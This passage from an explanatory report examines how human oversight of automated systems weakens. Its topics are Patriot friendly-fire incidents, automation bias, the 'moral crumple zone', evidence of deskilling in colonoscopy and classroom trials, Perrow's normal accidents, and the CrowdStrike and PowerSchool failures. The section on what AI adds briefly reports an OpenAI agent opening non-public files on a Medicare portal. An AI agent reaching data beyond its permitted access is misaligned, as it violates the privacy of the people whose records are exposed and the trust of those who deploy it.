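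On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site, but no one died.

In the first 30 days of combat, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to stop and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If the system had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, and crews would have been right to doubt most alarms.

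The Army taught its Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system, according to Kahn and colleagues, who draw on Army manuals and a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Official guidance made automatic mode the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the launch against a target that the system had misidentified.

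This is some evidence that past success weakens oversight, but doctrine and training, which an army can change, seem to have mattered at least as much. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army's later efforts to make crews more vigilant, blames a mix of human and machine failures.

The US Navy handled a similar system very differently. Its shipboard AEGIS system can also identify targets and fire automatically, but several trained sailors normally help identify an aircraft, and their manuals warn that equipment may fail. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes nevertheless shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending towards them, but they would have done better to trust AEGIS, which had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The accidents are too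 few, and their circumstances too different, to show which service's approach was safer.

### How results can improve while protection declines

An institution might not notice that its oversight has weakened. Suppose a hospital's software makes a recommendation in each of 1,000 cases, and a doctor reviews them all. The software is wrong 20 times and the doctor catches half of the errors, so 10 get through. The hospital then buys better software, which is wrong only five times in 1,000 cases. Because the doctor now meets an error in every 200 cases instead of every 50, she checks less carefully and catches only one in five. Four errors get through, so the hospital's results improve even though her checking has become worse. Later, a faulty update causes 50 errors. At that rate she misses 40 of them, compared with 25 at her earlier rate.

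| Per 1,000 cases | Errors by the software | Share the doctor catches | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 20 | Half | 10 |
| Better software | 5 | One in five | 4 |
| After the faulty update | 50 | One in five | 40 |
| After the faulty update, if the doctor had stayed as vigilant as before | 50 | Half | 25 |

Until the update, the hospital sees only that errors reaching patients have fallen from ten to four. It would struggle to detect the doctor's decline even if it looked. A doctor who still caught half of all errors would catch at most one out of five about 19% of the time by chance. The hospital would need several thousand cases, or a set of test cases with planted errors, to be reasonably sure she had become less careful. Bainbridge warned against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would then stop trusting it.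 Planted cases carry some of the same risk if doctors cannot tell afterwards which errors were tests.

The better software may still be worth having. If the old software never had a bad update, the new software would let fewer errors through overall as long as less than a sixth of all cases fell in faulty periods. But this calculation treats all errors as equal, and 40 in quick succession might do more damage than 40 spread over several years. The example may also exaggerate the danger, because a doctor who noticed a few strange recommendations in one morning would probably start checking more carefully. The drop from half to one in five is an assumption, and the real figure probably varies with the task and how the hospital organises the review.

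### When adding a person makes decisions worse

Some researchers object that human review can reduce accuracy even when the reviewer is paying attention. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed.

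People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

In one set of experiments in the review, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average.

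This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on human review as a safeguard, because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews as AI improves. The diagnostic trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who could consult it fits this pattern. Sweden's breast-screening trial does not settle the matter, because it had no group of women whose mammograms were read by software alone.

However, the experiments varied widely, and many used online workers or students who had no responsibility for the outcome. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and these showed a small average gain that could easily be due to chance. The poor results may therefore reflect the common practice of having a person decide after seeing the AI's output more than human involvement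 in general.

Oversight also has purposes other than improving average accuracy. Suppose software working alone makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, two of them fatal, and adding a doctor raises the total to 14 but cuts the fatal errors to one. Accuracy has fallen, yet most patients would prefer to have the doctor. A reviewer may also protect against a faulty update, a benefit that an experiment with unchanging software cannot measure. And somebody has to be able to refuse an unlawful order, or listen to a patient who says the record is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons may rule out full automation.

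These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but only if that person really does the job. A doctor who accepts every recommendation neither reduces the software's accuracy nor catches its fatal errors. A hospital should therefore decide which mistakes it wants its reviewers to catch and test whether they do. For a fair comparison, it should also test people working alone, because they make terrible mistakes too. Misidentification was behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to the research organisation CNA (2018). In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

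### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, people tend to blame the person who was supposed to provide it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, an operator who had little control over an accident protects the system and its makers by absorbing the blame.

Sánchez points out that a doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. Requiring a doctor's signature can therefore move the legal risk onto the doctor without making patients any safer.

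Kahn and colleagues describe an older and far more damaging example, which did not involve AI. Faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Managers and investigators found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong. The sub-postmasters had to answer for the software's figures although they had no control over it.

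Blame does not always fall this way. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, and did not find them negligent. That was probably fair to the crew, but when everybody has followed the rules, investigators also have to ask who wrote them. Kahn and colleagues observe that after accidents with self-driving cars, people often blame the software and overlook the driver's misuse of it. American regulators investigating Tesla's Autopilot found fault with both. Foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes, and the design had done too little to keep drivers attentive.

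Blaming the wrong person also makes the next accident more likely. If the hospital in the example dismissed the doctor who let 40 errors through, her replacement would face the same 1,000 cases on the same screen and would probably become just as inattentive. Other doctors might stop reporting their own near misses.

Kahn expects armed forces to hold commanders and operators responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do when a ship runs aground. Holding a commander responsible can be reasonable, because a commander can demand more training, slow the pace of operations or refuse to use the system. It is much harder to justify for a junior officer who has 20 seconds per target and can do none of those things.

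## Loss of skill among doctors, students and soldiers

People who have to correct a machine, or take over from it, need to know how to do the work. The third premise of the case against rapid adoption is that people lose this skill, or never develop it, once a machine does the work that would have given them practice. Unlike automation bias, which appears while the machine is running, loss of skill appears only when people work without the machine.

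### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Deskilling is the decline of a skill that a person once had. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill in the first place. In a randomised trial that Lenharo also describes, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. A junior programmer who works this way every day may never learn the material, though a trial of a single task can't establish that.

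Mis-skilling means learning to repeat a machine's errors. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases*, asked volunteers to classify images of made-up tissue samples. Some received advice, supposedly from an AI system, that was consistently wrong about one type of sample. These volunteers kept making the same mistake after the advice stopped. The task was artificial and the volunteers had no medical training to help them judge the advice, so doctors might resist it better.

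People who have lost a skill may recover it with practice, but those who never learned it need a teacher. Mis-skilling, in which people learn errors, may be the hardest of these problems to correct because they have no reason to think they need help.

### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software ran automatically on some dates and was off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before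 and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and Romańczyk called the results a surprise, according to Fortune (2025).

Something other than AI may have caused part of the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of the study's colonoscopies after the software arrived, compared with 795 in a similar period before. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor inspected the bowel. The mix of patients also changed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and point out that the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for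 over a third of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a specialist's commentary on the study, Zhou (2025) concludes that some differences between the groups probably remained after the adjustment.

Even with the software, the doctors' detection rate was only 25.3%, below the 28.4% they had managed earlier without it. The doctors may have become less skilled, with the software compensating for about half of the loss. Alternatively, the workload or the patients may have changed, which would have lowered detection with and without AI. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

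The fall was also larger among the five female doctors, who went from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male doctors, who went from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's change could easily be chance. Doctors who do unusually well in one three-month period tend to do less well in the next, whatever equipment they use. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient barely changed, so any loss of skill was probably mostly in finding smaller growths.

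Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the software. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. A habit of waiting for the software's box to appear could form within weeks and might disappear as quickly.

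The Norwegian trial gives some reason to think so. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had the AI software, while they had it and after it was removed. Their unaided results were much the same at the end as at the beginning.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
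| Colonoscopies | 1,443 without AI, plus 734 with it | 5,013 over three periods |
| When doctors worked unaided after exposure | On days between AI days | After the software had gone |
| What counted as success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided, before | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | Experienced 26.7%, inexperienced 39.5% |
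| Unaided, afterwards | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains much of the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their exposure was stronger, and the effect may fade once the software is gone. That is plausible, although the Norwegian doctors had each done far more procedures with AI, about 134 compared with about 39 in the Polish data, which left out some that the Polish doctors did. If the explanation is right, the Polish result is a better guide to what happens during a brief outage, and the Norwegian result is a better guide to what happens when a hospital stops using the software.

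The two studies also measured different things. Polyp-detection software mostly helps doctors find tiny growths, so doctors may overlook these when they work without it. The Norwegian study's measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed this loss of skill. It also relied on each doctor's own estimate of polyp size.

The software did not measurably help the experienced Norwegian doctors, and some disliked its alerts. People are unlikely to become dependent on a tool they barely use or trust, so a trial in which the software helped doctors more would have been a stronger test of whether relying on it erodes their skills.

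The inexperienced doctors did their final-period colonoscopies an average of 17 months after their first-period ones. They should have improved over that time with or without AI, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used the software, which would have shown how much detection changed for other reasons.

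The Polish and Norwegian results contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. Failing to find a loss of skill in 13 doctors does not rule one out, and for both groups of Norwegian doctors the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, almost as large as the Polish one.

Other evidence does not settle the question. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced the software and found no decline in unaided detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls it a "reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues note that three years of practice might have concealed a loss there too. Sánchez classes the colonoscopy evidence of deskilling as a "signal", meaning that it comes from a single study or from designs open to other explanations. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a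 wider review, finds the studies inconsistent. In a reply to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), three of the Polish researchers called their own work hypothesis-generating.

Some experienced doctors probably look less carefully when software they are used to is unavailable for a day, but it is much more doubtful that they lose the ability to look carefully.

### Trainees taught with the software

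Trainees might be more vulnerable, since they have no earlier skill to return to. In a letter published alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will look for the software's markings instead of polyps and never develop the search habits of the best doctors. They are particularly concerned about serrated lesions, which are often flat and hard to see.

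The only direct comparison, however, favoured training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors at a Polish centre, three trained with the software and three without it. It examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did alone and without AI, after at least 500 under supervision. The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and sessile lesions, the type that most concerned Levartovsky and Kopylov, in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%.

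Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software acted like a second observer. Because it raised many false alarms, trainees often had to stop and look closely at the bowel wall, and they may have kept the habit. They spent about a minute longer on the inspection than the others, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.

The study covered 6,000 patients but only six trainee doctors, which is the sample size that matters for this question. The trainees were not randomly assigned to their training and had different mentors, and one unusually careful trainee could account for much of the gap. The researchers also had no record of how many adenomas each trainee found during training. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that anyone who learns with AI will be helpless without it. This software highlighted areas and left trainees to decide what they were seeing, so they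 still practised much of the skill themselves.

### Students tested without the chatbot

A student has far less to do when a chatbot answers the question. The clearest school experiment, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. After a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised problems either with their books alone or with one of two versions of a GPT-4 chatbot. They then took an exam on the same material without help.

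Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils who used books, but 17% worse in the exam. Another version of the chatbot had instructions to give hints instead of answers, and drew on teachers' notes about common mistakes. Pupils who used this version did 127% better in practice than the book group and about as well in the exam.

The guarded tutor largely prevented the harm, but although its users did much better on practice problems, they showed no measurable gain in learning. A school that looked only at pupils' homework would have judged either version a great success. The lower exam results among users of the ordinary chatbot suggest that many used it to get answers without working through the problems. Wrong explanations may also have contributed, because GPT-4 made mistakes on many of the problems. Current models make far fewer mistakes, which reduces one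 source of harm but gives pupils even less reason to work out the answer themselves.

Newer trials have found the same pattern in other tasks. In the fraction experiment by Liu and others, people who lost their assistant did worse than those who had never had one, and in the Anthropic trial, working engineers learned less when they used AI. Zhou also mentions a study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than those who wrote without AI tools. That is weaker evidence, because people would be expected to work less hard while getting help. A stronger test would be how well they later write alone.

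These trials mostly tested people soon after they had used AI. They are strong evidence that people can finish a task with AI and learn little from it. They do not show that pupils leave school knowing less, since teachers may notice a gap and reteach the topic. To find out, researchers would have to assign whole classes to different rules on AI for a year or more and give them all the same exams, taken without AI.

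### Whether people notice the loss

Lenharo reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in an American survey published in June 2026 worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The share of physicians who were concerned was even higher in the American Medical Association's survey. In the Ipsos poll, just over half of the teachers thought that AI made critical thinking harder to learn.

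These surveys are poor evidence of how much skill people have lost, because people seem to be bad at judging this. In the Turkish experiment, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo that this happens because good performance feels like competence, even when people perform well because "they're basically borrowing skills from the AI".

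*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch among students and staff at one German institute, who were surveyed three times over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96% of participants. In the last survey, only 48% solved the hardest of four mathematical problems, but the share who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher. The study cannot show whether anyone's skills declined, because each survey had at most 36 participants, there was no comparison group, and some people joined or left between surveys. People who don't use AI can also be overconfident about hard problems.

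Worrying about losing a skill may still be useful if it leads people to practise. A doctor who thinks she is getting worse at spotting disease can ask to work without the software for a week. If she had never thought about it, she would probably discover the problem during an outage.

### Soldiers

The evidence on soldiers is very thin. Armed forces adopted AI for planning and targeting only recently, and they rarely publish how well their staff do without it. The closest parallel in the medical literature is a study the Polish researchers cite in their reply to critics, in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying skills. But flying by hand is a physical skill, so the study is weak evidence about whether intelligence officers will forget how to weigh conflicting reports.

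The best-documented military case of a lapsed skill involves satellite navigation rather than AI. In 1998 the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, which teaches officers to work out a ship's position from the sun and stars. Satellite positioning was faster and far more accurate. The academy brought the course back in 2015 because it feared an enemy could interfere with the satellite signals.

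The officers who trained in between were never-skilled because of a deliberate decision about the curriculum, so the gap was easy to see. It was also fairly easy to fill, since the method is in textbooks and a cadet can practise it on any clear night. An analyst's knowledge may be harder to restore. Someone who spends hundreds of hours watching drone video may learn how a school looks from the air at different times of day without ever writing it down. If software marks the vehicles and buildings, the next analyst might not spend those hours, and the loss could go unnoticed because no course would be cut from the timetable.

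This concern is reasonable but so far unproven. An army could test it by having the same kind of staff plan part of each annual exercise without the software and comparing their errors from year to year.

### When the gain is worth the loss

Automation can be worthwhile even if people lose some skill. Suppose that doctors in a hospital find an adenoma in 28% of patients before they get the software, 34% when they use it, and 22% when they later have to work without it. The 28% and 22% are close to the Polish results. The 34% is not, and assumes that the software improves detection by about a fifth, the average in randomised trials.

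If the software is available for a share *p* of colonoscopies, the average detection rate is 34*p* + 22(1 − *p*), which is higher than 28 when *p* is more than one half. More generally, if the software raises the detection rate by *G* points when it is on and lowers it by *L* points when it is off, the average rises when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

The answer depends heavily on which evidence is used. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the software raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. But her own unit at Stanford tried the software for three months, found no benefit and stopped using it.

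| Evidence used | Gain with AI | Loss without it | Software pays if available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 6 points | 6 points | More than 50% of the time |
| Gain from 44 trials, loss from Poland | 8 points | 6 points | More than 43% of the time |
| Poland alone | None (3 points lower) | 6 points | Never |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 8 points | None detected | At any level |

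If the gain is real, rare outages barely reduce it. Suppose the hospital does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and the software is down for 1% of them. On the illustration's figures, the outages would cause doctors to miss adenomas in about one more patient a year. The hospital would still find adenomas in about 59 more patients a year than before it had the software.

A fault that nobody notices is worse because it can last much longer. If an update made the software useless for three months, the doctors would miss adenomas in about 30 patients that they would have found with working software. The number could be higher if the doctors relied on the software's prompts as heavily as the British breast-screening readers did.

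The hospital also has to consider doctors who never learned to work without the software. If they would find adenomas in only 12% of patients without it, the software would still be worth using as long as it was available for more than about 73% of colonoscopies, which is easy to achieve in an ordinary year. The 12% figure is pessimistic, as the doctors in the study by Orzeszko and colleagues did far better.

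The result changes if the hospital loses the software altogether. If the supplier went out of business after five years, the losses would cancel out the earlier gains after another five years if doctors' unaided rate had fallen to 22% and stayed there, or in less than two years if it stayed at 12%. The case for keeping up unaided skill therefore depends much less on everyday outages than on how likely the hospital is to lose the software altogether and how quickly its staff could relearn the work.

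The calculation has two large weaknesses. It counts every adenoma equally, although most of the extra ones are small and may never become dangerous. It also assumes that outages happen at random. Hospital computer outages roughly do, but an enemy will try to disable military equipment when it is most needed. A navy whose satellite positioning worked 99% of the time would still be in trouble if the failures came in the first few days of a war.

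### Skills that may deserve to lapse

Some skills are not worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the American hospital group MetroHealth, told Tanner he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and fix it if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

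Van de Sande and colleagues make a related argument about the Polish doctors. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else, which the letter calls "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps might put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. On this view, the change is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong.

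This is possible, but the Polish study did not measure any of the skills that might have improved. Chehade's account is one surgeon's recollection, and it covers "many" complications, not all. While the technique was developing, hospitals still had older surgeons who could open an abdomen in an emergency. Patients might have fared worse if those surgeons had retired before the new methods were ready.

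His example does suggest that one way to choose which skills to keep is to ask whether people still need them to judge the machine. Nobody needs to know how to make fire with sticks to see that a match has failed to light. A surgeon can likewise see that a robotic operation is going wrong without being able to perform the open version, though somebody may still need to perform it. Celestial navigation is worth keeping by this test, because a position taken from the stars is usually accurate to within a mile or so, which is enough to show that a false satellite signal has put the ship 20 miles off course.

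During a colonoscopy, AI software draws boxes around areas that may be polyps. Doctors practise recognising polyps each time they judge whether a marked area is one. But to notice polyps the software has missed, they have to search the bowel themselves, and this is the habit most likely to weaken.

People can sometimes judge a machine without doing its work themselves. Patients' records, for example, revealed failings in the Epic Sepsis Model that staff could not see at the bedside. For some systems, a hospital may be safer with a few good statisticians than with a rule that every doctor must keep practising. But while statistics can show that a program misses too many tumours, they arrive too late to help a doctor know whether it has just missed one in the patient being examined.

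The Anthropic trial suggests that the skills people need to check an AI's work may be among the first to suffer. The engineers who used the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which they would have to do when reviewing the assistant's programs.

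## Complexity and how linked systems fail

The fourth premise of the case against rapid adoption is that faults can spread. When a doctor misses a growth because she has stopped searching for it, the harm falls on one patient, but if institutions link their systems or buy them from the same company, a small mistake in one place may disrupt hundreds of others before anyone understands it.

### Perrow's normal accidents

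The theory behind this premise comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. One of his main examples was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor alone, but the operators had only minutes to work out what the combination meant.

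Perrow argued that such accidents come from two properties of a system, complex interaction and tight coupling. In complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. In tight coupling, one step follows another so directly that nobody can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, because the effects of a burst are predictable. A university is complex, but its loose coupling usually leaves time to fix a mistake such as a double-booked room. Perrow thought that a system with both properties was bound to have some accidents, however hard people tried to prevent them. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

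Safety devices do not necessarily solve the problem, because each one adds another part that can fail or mislead, as the light did. Perrow also argued that a tightly coupled system needs strict instructions from the centre, because there is no time for debate, but that people on the spot must be able to improvise when something unexpected happens. He doubted that one organisation could do both.

Critics object that the theory is hard to falsify. It does not predict how often accidents will happen, so a defender can explain away a plant's forty safe years by saying that an accident has not happened yet, or that the plant was less tightly coupled than it looked. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find an interaction that nobody expected. Researchers also have no agreed scale for measuring complexity or coupling. The theory is more useful as a source of narrower claims that researchers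 could test in advance. For example, hospitals where software sends drug orders straight to a dispensing machine should have larger clusters of errors than hospitals where a pharmacist checks each order first.

### What AI adds

Engineers can specify what most parts of a power plant should do, as they can for pharmacy software that blocks any dose above a set limit. But nobody can write a complete specification for a language model, whose answers may change with small differences in the request, or even when the request is the same. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models questions about nuclear policy, repeating each question five times. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. The researchers reordered the options each time and used a setting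 that allows random variation, so other settings might give steadier answers, though those answers could still be wrong.

Unpredictability matters more when software can act. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

AI systems can also change without any visible sign. Suppose a hospital tests a program that predicts which patients will need intensive care, finds it accurate, and connects it to the software that reserves beds. A year later the supplier updates the model, or the hospital takes over a clinic with much older patients. The screen looks the same and nothing has broken, but the program now underestimates the risk for many patients, so the bed software reserves too few beds. A worn pump may leak or make a noise, but staff at the bedside may not notice that a prediction program performs badly,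 as the case of the Epic Sepsis Model showed.

AI systems increasingly respond to each other. A hospital's software might learn which wording gets an insurance claim paid, and the insurer's software might then learn to flag that wording. Each organization could test its own software thoroughly and still be unable to predict how the two would interact, especially if the other kept its software secret.

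Adding AI does not always make a system more dangerous. A model monitoring thousands of instruments might have detected the stuck valve at Three Mile Island from the pattern of temperatures and pressures. Whether such a model reduces overall risk depends partly on whether it only alerts operators or also closes valves itself.

### Long chains and shared suppliers

A process with many steps can fail often even when each step is reliable. Suppose an AI agent handles a referral in twenty steps, from reading the doctor's letter to booking the scan and sending the result back. If each step goes right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty go right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one referral in five would have an error somewhere. For the whole process to work 99% of the time, each step would have to go right about 99.95% of the time.

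Checking helps a great deal. If staff caught nine out of ten errors before they reached the next step, about 98% of referrals would go through correctly. This assumes staff stayed equally alert at all twenty steps, which research on automation bias gives reason to doubt.

The errors may not be independent either. If the same few illegible letters caused the errors at every step, the mistakes would cluster in those referrals, and up to 99% of referrals could go through without error. The 82% figure therefore illustrates the risk of long chains but is not a forecast for any particular one.

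A shared component or supplier is much more dangerous when many institutions depend on it, because its failure can make them all fail together. This is called a common-cause failure. If 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious computer outage in any year, there will be one outage a year on average (100 × 1% = 1), however they buy their software. The table assumes that the hospitals' outages come only from their suppliers and that different suppliers fail independently.

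| | 100 separate suppliers | Two suppliers with 50 hospitals each | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospital outages per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no outage | 37% | 98% | 99% |
| Chance that all 100 hospitals have an outage in the same year | Practically zero | 0.01% | 1% |

When 100 hospitals share one supplier, nearly every year passes without an outage. With separate suppliers, they would have about five outages in five years, so a manager who compared the records over that period would probably conclude that the shared system was safer.

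Outages also do more harm when they coincide, which the average does not show. If one hospital loses its computers, ambulances can take patients to the next one, but if all 100 lose them on the same day, there is nowhere nearby to send patients. The few engineers who know how to repair the system also have 100 hospitals to help.

Sharing a supplier can still be sensible because a large company may be able to afford better engineers and security than 100 small ones. If it cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%, the average would fall to one hospital outage every five years, although all 100 hospitals would still fail together about once in 500 years. Using two suppliers would make a total failure much rarer, but only if they didn't share a dependency, such as the same cloud company or language model.

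Sharing a model can also spread mistakes without causing an outage. When thousands of teachers mark essays, some are too harsh and others too generous. If they all used one model that undervalued a particular style of writing, pupils who wrote in that style would lose marks whichever school they attended.

### Hospitals and the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the computers could not restart properly, so staff had to repair them by hand.

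The American Hospital Association (2024) reported the same day that some American hospitals noticed little or no effect. Others had trouble with medical technology, communications or outside services, and had to delay or cancel procedures or send patients elsewhere. Some local emergency call centres also stopped working, so the outage could affect even hospitals that did not use CrowdStrike's product.

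A later study in *JAMA Network Open* estimated that the CrowdStrike outage interrupted digital services at at least 759 US hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. More than a fifth of the outages the researchers observed involved services that patients use directly. The researchers had regularly checked from outside whether hospitals' internet-connected systems were responding. This method can cover many hospitals quickly, but it misses equipment that is not exposed to the internet and does not show whether any patient was harmed.

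The crash was caused by an ordinary mismatch between a data file and the program that read it, not by the AI that CrowdStrike uses to recognise attacks. CrowdStrike could have discovered the fault by sending the update to a small number of machines first, so this was not quite the kind of accident that Perrow thought unavoidable. The outage is much better evidence for the danger of tight coupling. Automatic delivery can protect thousands of institutions from a new attack within minutes, but it can break their computers just as quickly. A delay of a few hours would loosen the coupling but leave most customers exposed to attack for longer.

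Hospital staff could see the CrowdStrike failure immediately because their screens turned blue, but a faulty update to a scan-reading program could go unnoticed in every hospital that used it.

### Schools and the PowerSchool breach

PowerSchool supplies software and storage to schools in the United States and Canada. In December 2024, an attacker used compromised login details to get into its pupil-records system and customer-support portal, according to Mobile ID World's *Ontario And Alberta Investigation Finds Inadequate Safeguards In PowerSchool Student Data Breach*. Ontario's privacy commissioner said about 5.2 million Canadians were affected. PowerSchool paid a ransom, but the attacker then also demanded money from school boards, including Toronto's, according to an article carried by the Canadian privacy group FIPA.

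The PowerSchool breach exposed a weakness shared by institutions with little else in common. Alberta OIPC's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025), by the province's privacy commissioner, covers the Calgary school board, rural districts, a charter school and a French-language region. The breach also reached far beyond the current generation of pupils, parents and teachers, according to Newfoundland and Labrador OIPC's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001*.

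The investigators found gaps in PowerSchool's security but also criticised the schools. Global News reports that some or all of the education bodies had left privacy and security terms out of their contracts and had no effective way to check whether PowerSchool kept its promises. School boards also lacked adequate plans for responding to a breach.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that AI played a part. The breach also fits Perrow's theory poorly, because stolen passwords are among the most familiar ways into a computer system. But it does show that a school board can depend on a system for years without being able to judge how safe it is. Adding AI could increase the risk. A tutoring program may store every mistake a child makes and every question they ask, and an agent that can read pupils' records gives an attacker another way to reach those records.

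Schools are fairly loosely coupled. If the tutoring software stops working, the teacher can use a textbook, and a wrongly marked essay can usually be marked again. The tightly coupled parts are mostly shared databases and national exams held on a single day.

### Could opposing forces escalate before commanders react?

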